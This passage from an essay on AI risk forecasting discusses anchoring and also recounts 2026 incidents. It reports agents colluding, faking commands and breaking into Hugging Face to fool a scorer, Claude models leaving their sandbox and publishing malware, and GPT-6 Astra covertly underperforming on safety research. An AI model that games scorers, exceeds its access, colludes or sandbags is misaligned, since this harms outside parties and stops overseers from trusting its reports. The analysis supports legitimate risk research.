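The boat race, which comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is a case of reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. By 2026 the examples were more serious. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed in May that an internal model had got around restrictions on its test environment to post results on a public website, although it had been told to use an internal channel.

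Anthropic discovered the January break-in only in August, when it was collecting records to share with METR. For about six months, until OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed other break-ins in late July, anyone who said that misaligned AI had not yet harmed an outsider was wrong and had no way of knowing it. The third threshold could be even harder to notice, because it concerns what an AI could do and the world might pass it without any visible event.

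### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with safeguards reduced so that it could see the most they could do. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident that followed on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to leave each other messages. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, although they recognised that this was outside their task.

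Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had got those answers, so they spent days trying to fool it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check.

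The incident met all four conditions for harm to outsiders. The agents were capable of the attack, they used means that OpenAI rejected, a shared internal service gave them a route to the internet, and nobody stopped them in time. The first message of this kind dates from a training run on 12 May. One team at OpenAI saw some of the activity later that month, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant that activity was. The alert that uncovered the incident came on 19 July, almost ten weeks after the first message.

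OpenAI has since become much faster at detecting such behavior. In September, an agent got past its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot, and the company's new monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布GPT-6.1 Astra新模型* (2026). One agent querying a chatbot is easier to catch than hundreds of agents working together, so the improvement is probably smaller than the two figures suggest. Still, a company can change the "not stopped" condition within two months.

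The incident provides much less evidence about the third threshold. The investigation's terms excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. A forecaster would most want those facts when estimating the chance of losing control.

### What Cotra got wrong

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, works on the risk of losing control of AI and had read OpenAI's first public account before she started. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she had badly wrong despite this background.

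| Subject | What Cotra had assumed | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A few agents had escaped separately, or one had created several others | About 1,200 separate agents had joined forces |
| Communication | Agents sometimes came across each other's files | Agents used several message boards, and sent over 70,000 messages and files on the main one in less than a week |
| Aim | Agents wanted to steal the answers | Most wanted to learn about the scorer so that they could undermine it |
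| Cooperation | Presumably, each agent looked after its own task | Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group |
| Concealment | Agents had not yet made sophisticated attempts to hide what they did | About 7% of the records studied contained faked commands |

Cotra was mistaken about a past event that the company responsible had already described, and none of the other examples was a forecast either. Forecasters have far less evidence about how a model that has not been trained yet will behave.

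A forecaster's mistakes about cooperation and concealment matter most for loss of control, because a forecaster who pictures AIs acting alone and in the open will be too optimistic about stopping them. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, not people, and the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. But people would rely on the same records to find out what an AI had done, and a better fake would be harder to find.

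Cotra wrote that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, the attack felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. The figure describes perceived progress toward takeover, not its probability or date. It would put takeover less than six months away only if progress continued at the same rate, but nobody has a way to measure that progress, and the rest could be much harder. These agents lost their access when Hugging Face cut them off. An AI that took over would have to keep going after people noticed it and tried to shut it down.

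Ajeya Cotra also doubts that the world will get another warning before it is too late. In an interview on 1 September (Patel, 2026), she called the attack possibly the clearest warning shot we would ever get. If she is right, forecasters can't expect a larger but still survivable incident to signal the critical period.

### Foreseeing the capability but not the behaviour

The day after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) asked whether people should have expected it, and concluded that expert assessments and several independent cybersecurity benchmarks had already implied that leading models could do something like this. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute had found that Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a realistic simulated company network, a task it estimated would take human experts several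 days.

This judgement was made after the event, when it is easy to pick out the tests that pointed the right way, and it concerned models that already existed. Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were far above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability, so a forecaster who had extended that trend at the start of the year would have expected the capability too late. Testers could recognise the ability once a model had it, but this does not show that they could have predicted its arrival date years in advance.

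Epoch AI treats the model's choice to use this ability as a separate matter. There had been hints of that choice too. The UK institute had described a model that was accidentally given an impossible challenge and tried to get into the system running the test. Nobody seems to have expected hundreds of agents to do this together for days.

One reason behaviour is harder to foresee is that a test of ability looks for the best an AI can do, and a few successes are enough. A test of behaviour has to find the worst it will do, which may be rare. Suppose an AI does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000. A developer who examines 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the company then starts 30,000 runs, the chance that at least one goes wrong is

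1 − (1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 95%

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and a single agent set up the main message board, after which the runs were no longer independent. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and that over 90% of them quickly joined in. Watching those agents one at a time would not have revealed what they would do as a group.

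Planners should base their deadline for safeguards mainly on capability, because safeguards have to work by the time an AI could do irreversible harm, even if no AI has yet tried anything comparable. The likelihood of that harm also depends on how the AI behaves, which planners can't predict. They should therefore give a wide range for the likelihood rather than assume that every capable AI will attack or that none will.

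The deadline also depends on how quickly downloadable models catch up with those of the leading companies. Epoch AI cites estimates that GLM 5.2, a Chinese model anyone could download, was about as good at hacking as Anthropic models released four to seven months earlier. Epoch couldn't tell whether the same lag would apply to the big jump made by Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol. If it does, a few companies would control a dangerous ability for well under a year, and after that no single company could shut down every copy of the models that have it.

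### Anthropic changes its explanation

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The January case was later added as a fourth. Each time, the model had been told it had no internet access, but an error in the test setup had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

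In July, Anthropic regarded these incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the company took this to be its belief. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and added stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted in much the same way, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and pursued their tasks recklessly. It also said it had relied too heavily on Claude's statements about what it believed.

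Of the four conditions, a forecaster in July would have blamed opportunity, because somebody had left an internet connection open. Six weeks later she would also have had to raise her estimate for misalignment, even though the incidents hadn't changed, because an estimate of how often AI is misaligned depends on how closely people have looked.

Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, partly because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the exercise was real. One type of monitor would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning would have led it to classify everything as unreal. But the company's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

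A fifth case is harder to attribute to a badly configured test, because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online, which the institute reported on 4 August.

### OpenAI shelves a release

Misalignment has already changed what companies release. OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done.

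The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was worse than the model before it on both of those measures. According to 凤凰网, it sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools even where that might be a security risk. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from being lazy, since users also want it to keep working when it meets an obstacle. The Hugging Face agents showed an extreme form of the same persistence.

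A company that cancels a model's release may still run it internally. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that it never meant to release. Jain seems to accept the point, saying in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) that development has to be safe inside the company as well as when a model reaches users. Public release would hardly matter for a Superhuman AI Researcher, because its main customer would be its own developer.

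Misalignment can also delay the abilities that forecasters are trying to date. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting the main one on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had been insisting at about that time that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Delays of a few weeks at one company are much smaller than the other uncertainties in these forecasts, but they could grow if each new generation brings problems that take longer to fix.

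### Does the danger arrive with the automated researcher?

If Lifland and colleagues are right that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027 and that companies are not on track to align it, the critical period begins next year or very soon after.

The events of 2026 give this view some support. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and that training had reinforced the cheating. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the attack a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its tasks in ways nobody intended. Companies train models to succeed, so on this account further training of the same kind will produce more of this behaviour in more capable systems. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, a post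 in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, argues that better safeguards won't be enough as models improve and that developers have to fix the training itself, which they don't know how to do.

Others think these are ordinary failures that developers can fix by ordinary means. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* stresses that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the guardrails, so the test measured the limit of the models' abilities, not their normal behavior. Developers can remove impossible tasks, reward models for giving up when they should, and close the channels agents use to communicate. Anthropic says its models never tried to hide what they had done, work with other agents, or pursue anything beyond the assigned exercise. Its newer models misbehaved less often in a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, though still at a rate that worried the company.

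The second view is probably right about these particular failures. None of the agents seems to have wanted power for its own sake, and their ambitious project was an attempt to score better on a test. But fixing known faults is different from aligning a system that does research faster than people can check it. GPT-6.1 Astra got worse at staying within its limits only a month after OpenAI had announced stricter alignment requirements, though OpenAI caught the problem before release, as its process is supposed to do.

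The disagreement is over whether people will keep noticing failures in time to correct them. There are reasons to doubt that they will. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which made tests before release less reliable. OpenAI considered GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, but eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model's written reasoning was also harder to monitor. If that continues, a drop in observed failures could mean that models are behaving better or that people are missing more, and observers would be unable to tell which.

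The optimists don't need to dispute when the critical period will begin. They can accept that an AI able to take control will exist in 2028 and still think it will probably be aligned, or that people will catch any misalignment. Their argument lowers the chance of harm in the illustrative table without changing the first column.

### Why today's models can seem mostly safe

Expecting danger in about three years is consistent with regarding today's models as mostly safe. In the illustrative table, the chance of losing control rises from 0.1% in 2026 to 7% in 2029 only because the AI becomes more capable, while the chance that it is misaligned stays the same.

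If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would double nine times in three years, and AI would be able to do tasks about 500 times as long. The Hugging Face agents got in each other's way, misread how they were being scored, and lost most of their coordinators when many runs ended at once. A far more capable group with the same habits might have none of these problems.

"Safe" can mean that a model has good aims or that it is too weak for its aims to matter much. A forecaster who calls today's models mostly safe may mean only that they are weak, and that kind of safety disappears as models improve. Even in this second sense they are only mostly safe, because models that can't take over the world have already broken into several organisations.

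Models are also likely to get more opportunities to cause harm, even if their aims improve. A company that uses AI for more of its research will give it more computing power, wider access and longer stretches without supervision, because these make the AI more useful. Conversely, someone could consistently think that today's models are badly misaligned and still expect no critical period before 2045, because she expects their abilities to level off.

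## Correcting for anchoring on current systems

Nobody can examine the AI of 2029, so forecasters imagine it by starting from the AI they know. This makes them prone to a mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974 and called anchoring. People often estimate an unknown quantity by adjusting a starting value, and they usually adjust it too little.

In their best-known demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. They had rigged the wheel to stop at 10 or 65. The median guess was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the answer.

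Another of their experiments is closer to AI forecasting. They gave students five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and gave a second group the same product written from 8 down to 1. The median guess was about 500 in the first group and 2,250 in the second. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had time for only the first few multiplications, and they didn't adjust upwards nearly enough from there.

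Forecasters can reasonably start from today's AI, which is a much better starting point than a random number spun on a wheel, but they make a mistake if they adjust too little from it.

### Three years of doubling

If a quantity doubles in a fixed time, its growth over three years is

growth = 2^(36 ÷ doubling time in months)

Over three years, a seven-month doubling time, METR's original long-run figure, multiplies the time horizon by about 35, while a four-month doubling time multiplies it by 512. If the best models can now do tasks that take a person a working week, in three years they would be able to do tasks that take about eight months at the first rate, or about ten years at the second.

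Tenfold growth takes 23 months at the slower rate and 13 months at the faster one. A forecaster who pictures a tenfold improvement by December 2029 may think she is being generous, but she is describing a model from late 2028 at the slower rate, or early 2028 at the faster one. Any safeguards she designs for that model will be one to two years out of date by December 2029.

Growth may slow, and a horizon 512 times as long doesn't make an AI 512 times as useful. Still, anyone who expects much less than 35-fold growth is predicting a break in a trend that began in 2019, and should be able to explain what would cause it.

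### Sources of the anchor

The most obvious anchor is whatever current models do badly. In summer 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He suspected that they might be the wrong tool, since they didn't seem good at producing new insights. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that AI forecasters were now close to human performance and that his doubt about insight no longer held, because models were solving important open problems in mathematics.

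De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but tournament results support him. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares the ten best AI forecasters with professionals on the site Metaculus. The AI forecasters trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points that summer. The summer gap was not statistically significant. De Neufville had been right about the models of 2025, but he had judged them when they were furthest behind.

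Current behaviour can anchor a forecast of alignment in the same way. Someone who uses a polite, careful assistant every day will find it hard to imagine its successor breaking into another company's systems, while someone who has just read about the Hugging Face attack may find it equally hard to imagine a successor that stays within its limits.

People outside the AI companies also tend to judge the frontier by the models they can use. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes a research system that used an Anthropic model unavailable to the public and, by its third day of work, proved an 18-year-old conjecture in quantum computing. If a company's internal models are six months ahead and time horizons double every four months, the public models have about a third of the time horizon of the internal ones.

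This matters most for milestones inside the companies, such as the Superhuman AI Researcher. A forecaster whose trend uses public release dates can subtract the lag from her final date. If her data already include unreleased models, as METR's Anthropic data do, subtracting the lag would count it twice and make the date too early.

Forecasters can also anchor on one impressive release and expect everything to improve as quickly as its best result did. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 17.8%. The company had changed two of the test's settings for Astra, though it says the changes weren't aimed at this test. On LifeSciBench, a science benchmark, Astra scored 60.3%, up from Sol's 59.9%. A forecaster could conclude from this release that AI is advancing very rapidly or that it has stalled, depending on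 which result she saw first.

### How recent forecasts scored

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored his own and other people's forecasts against 18 months of progress. Some of his were loose predictions in his March 2025 article on AGI. He made others formally, though in a hurry, after joining the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in August 2025, which let him compare his forecasts with those of its experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

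| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
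| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. His forecast that the 80% time horizon would reach six hours by the end of 2026, however, looked on track. Progress was within the range he had given for three of his five formal forecasts, and much faster than he predicted for the other two.

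The worst forecasting miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. When former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

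Not every development came earlier than forecast. Todd and most other forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, which Todd counts as correct. His revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He also chose which of his informal predictions to score, so his review is a candid self-assessment rather than a controlled study.

AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends to the public, surveyed 421 people on where they expected AI to stand at the end of 2025. This evidence is tidier because everyone answered the same questions in advance. Epoch AI analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

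| Question | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
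| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecasts for research tasks and mathematics were almost exactly right. Many participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench contained the answer, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did.

These forecasters were unusual in that half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their revenue forecast was still barely half the true figure. Those who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later.

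### Whether anchoring explains the misses

The revenue miss looks most like anchoring, because the survey gave forecasters a starting figure. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic were together at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times from the survey's figure, but revenue grew about 4.8 times from the year-end figure. The outdated starting figure made forecasts too low by a factor of about 1.4, and underestimating growth added another factor of 1.4.

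SWE-bench gives a weaker test of the same idea. The survey first listed the best score as 55%, and its organisers raised this to 71.7% several weeks later, after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Some people who gave low forecasts had reasoned from the older score, which is consistent with anchoring, but the median forecast was still seven points too high.

Forecasts of public concern contradict the idea that forecasters generally stay too close to current values. Forecasters started from about 0.4% and guessed 2%, which was much too high. An analysis of earlier Metaculus forecasts, published by Open Philanthropy, likewise found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power. General anchoring on current values would have led them to underestimate both.

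Todd explains many of his misses differently. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was reasonable. If the old trend implies a score of 20% and the new one 60%, a forecaster who thinks them equally likely should expect about 40%. The result will probably be far from 40%, but that wouldn't show that the forecaster was biased.

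He also made a mistake similar to the students' multiplication. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as small, but on the curve that progress tends to follow, it is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected this.

Low forecasts can also have causes specific to one benchmark. Some people gave low forecasts for Cybench because they thought companies would avoid publicising high hacking scores. Others expected the benchmark to be hard and never extrapolated its past results.

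The many misses in Todd's table are also weaker evidence of bias than they seem. If AI as a whole speeds up, mathematics, programming and revenue will all beat the old trend. A forecaster who missed the acceleration will underestimate all three, so the errors are not separate pieces of evidence.

Anchoring probably explains part of the forecasting record, and uncertainty about the trend probably explains at least as much. Forecasters can do better without knowing the exact share of each. They can check that their starting figures are current, and estimate the factor by which a quantity will grow rather than the amount it will increase.

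### Forecasts that came too early

AI forecasters have also often made the opposite error and predicted progress too early. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training new ones, but hospitals still employ radiologists ten years later.

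Hinton was looking at programs that had become very good at recognising images, but reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. He made a mistake similar to seeing a model score 99.9% on a puzzle test and concluding that it can do anything a clever person can.

Two famous quotations are weak evidence of how well experts forecast, since people remember them because they were wrong. A 2016 survey asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events about six years later and judged that overall they had got the pace "just right". So experts don't always underestimate AI, and the misses since 2024 may reflect an unusually fast period of progress.

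Epoch AI has tried to measure the gap between AI's test scores and its performance at real work by giving AI tasks that Epoch's own employees do. Early in 2026, Epoch's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposed picking tasks that someone really does, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating the test regularly. AI failed every task in that trial.

In the larger October trial, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data centre research and experiment planning. According to *The Epoch Brief*, each model got about as much context as a new employee would, its own workspace and one attempt, with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65% of the marks. The paper describes this score as a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of those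 pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

November's newer models did not change this conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts, had trouble identifying the important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

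This is strong evidence that present models cannot yet replace a research staff, but much weaker evidence about what models will be able to do in 2029. The test also misses some progress, because Epoch AI drops tasks once AI can do them. It had already removed basic chart-making, which Fable 5.1 usually gets right in one try and which the organisation now partly automates.

### Alignment from one generation to the next

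Capabilities have tended to improve, but alignment has both improved and worsened, so a forecaster has less reason to assume that a future model's alignment will resemble that of the present one.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the safeguards used in public products, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Judged by this test alone, OpenAI had solved the problem in one model generation.

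Yet Astra had a fault that its predecessor essentially lacked. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research and about 10% when OpenAI presented it as safety research. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

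The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which grew during reinforcement learning for reasons the company hasn't fully identified. Even a very thorough study of GPT-5.6 Sol could not have measured this gap, because Sol had almost none.

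In a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain the model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, as Help Net Security (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

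Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model classifies 90% of scenarios as possible tests and always behaves well in those. An overall rate of 3.1% would then mean that it misbehaves in 31% of the remaining scenarios, not far below the old 39%. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 adjusts its behavior to tests to that degree, and the real improvement is probably large, but the published rate can't establish its size.

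Astra raises the same problem. According to the news site Transformer, it mentioned that it might be in a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It also wrote out less of its reasoning, so the true difference could be bigger. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this weakened its own alignment tests.

Whether a good result will last also depends on how the company achieved it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models at Anthropic. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though the training and test situations were very different. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why, also helped. Training directly on cases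 like those in the test improved the model's test score but not its results in separate audits.

In December, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May experiments, which showed that some kinds of training carry over and others don't. A forecaster should therefore give a low rate of misbehaviour more weight if it also appears in tests unlike anything the company trained on.

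Small chances of change add up over several model generations. If each new generation has a 20% chance of substantially changing some tendency, for better or worse, the chance that the tendency survives six generations without substantial change is 0.8^6, or about 26%. A forecast for 2029 should therefore allow for models that behave much better than today's and for models with faults nobody has seen yet.

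### A procedure for correcting a forecast

In Epoch AI's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Making that mistake would disqualify an AI as a Superhuman AI Researcher. To avoid anchoring on this failure, a forecaster needs to decide whether the leading AI will still be making the same mistake in December 2029.

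Before she considers the failure, she should write down what she expects the 2029 model to be like. At the two doubling times used earlier, it could do tasks that take people between eight months and ten years. A research project of that length contains many experiments, and an AI that regularly mistook faulty equipment for discoveries could hardly finish the project. So she can't expect the model both to complete long research projects and to make this mistake often. The mistake may become much rarer, or the time horizon may grow quickly only on tidy tasks that need little judgement.

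She then repeats the exercise as if it were about three years ago, to see how wrong she would have been. In 2024, GPT-4o had a time horizon of about six minutes. With the seven-month doubling time, she would have forecast about two hours for late 2026, but the best models have reached a working week, roughly twenty times as long. Her worries would have been out of date too. She might have asked whether an AI could run an experiment at all, or count the letters in "strawberry", but probably not whether it could interpret its own results.

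The next task is to list current failures with how long they have lasted and how fast they are shrinking.

| Failure | Earlier result | Later result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects below a professional's standard | 97.5% | 84.2% | About 8 months |
| AI forecasters' deficit against professionals | 20 points | 0.3 points | About a year |
| Marks missed on ARC-AGI-3 | 82.2% | 0.1% | One OpenAI generation |
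| Marks missed by the best model at Epoch AI | 35% | 18% | About a month |
| Share of a human research advance that AI failed to match | 85% | None yet | None yet |

The freelance figures come from the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare AI's work on real projects with a paid professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes it as 240 projects worth $144,000 in total. The success rate rose more than sixfold, from 2.5% to 15.8%, and another sixfold rise would cover nearly every project. This growth is easy to miss in the failure rate, which fell from 97.5% to 84.2%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that the newer models also had better supporting software, so the gain isn't due to the models alone.

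The last row is the most relevant to the misread experiment. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. One measurement isn't enough to calculate a rate of decline. The 17-point improvement at Epoch AI in a month doesn't make up for this, because it is an average over many kinds of work, and the remaining points may be the hardest to gain.

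Even a trend based on several measurements can mislead. AI forecasters fell further behind professionals from late 2024 to mid-2025 and then almost caught up, so a careful extrapolation in the summer of 2025 would have wrongly predicted that the gap would keep growing.

A forecaster has to separate the limits of current systems that may last from those that will probably pass. A failure is likely to pass if people can easily check whether an answer is right, because companies can then train models to avoid it. It is more likely to last if it has persisted through several generations of models that improved rapidly in other ways, or if real-world feedback is slow. Difficulty learning from experience may be a lasting limit. In July 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that models struggled to get better at a complex board game by playing it.

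Astra's blunder involved two failures. The first was not noticing the blank answers in the records, which looks like a passing problem because a program could flag them in seconds. The second was misjudging which experiment was worth running, which may persist longer because it may take months to learn whether such a choice was good. The forecaster might give a 90% chance that the first problem will be rare by December 2029 and a 65% chance that AI will equal the best human researchers at choosing experiments. Only the second estimate should have much influence on her date for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

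Finally, she records these numbers before the next big release, because without a record it is easy to remember having expected whatever happened. She also records a prediction she can check soon, such as a 50% chance that some model will meet Epoch AI's full standard for planning experiments by June 2027.

A forecaster's record also shows whether she overreacts to new models. When o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%, people in the AI Digest survey raised their forecasts for the end of 2025. The median went from about 30% below the eventual result to about 10% above it, so they overshot but ended up closer than if they had ignored o3. Part of the overshoot may have come from the score itself, because the 25% was OpenAI's own measurement and Epoch AI later got about 19%.

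If the next model plans experiments much better, she should raise her 65%, but wait for an independent test before raising it by the full amount. If it makes the same mistake as Astra, she should lower the figure a little. She should not also move her whole timeline earlier to correct for anchoring, because a forecast that multiplies today's abilities by 35 or 512 already does that.
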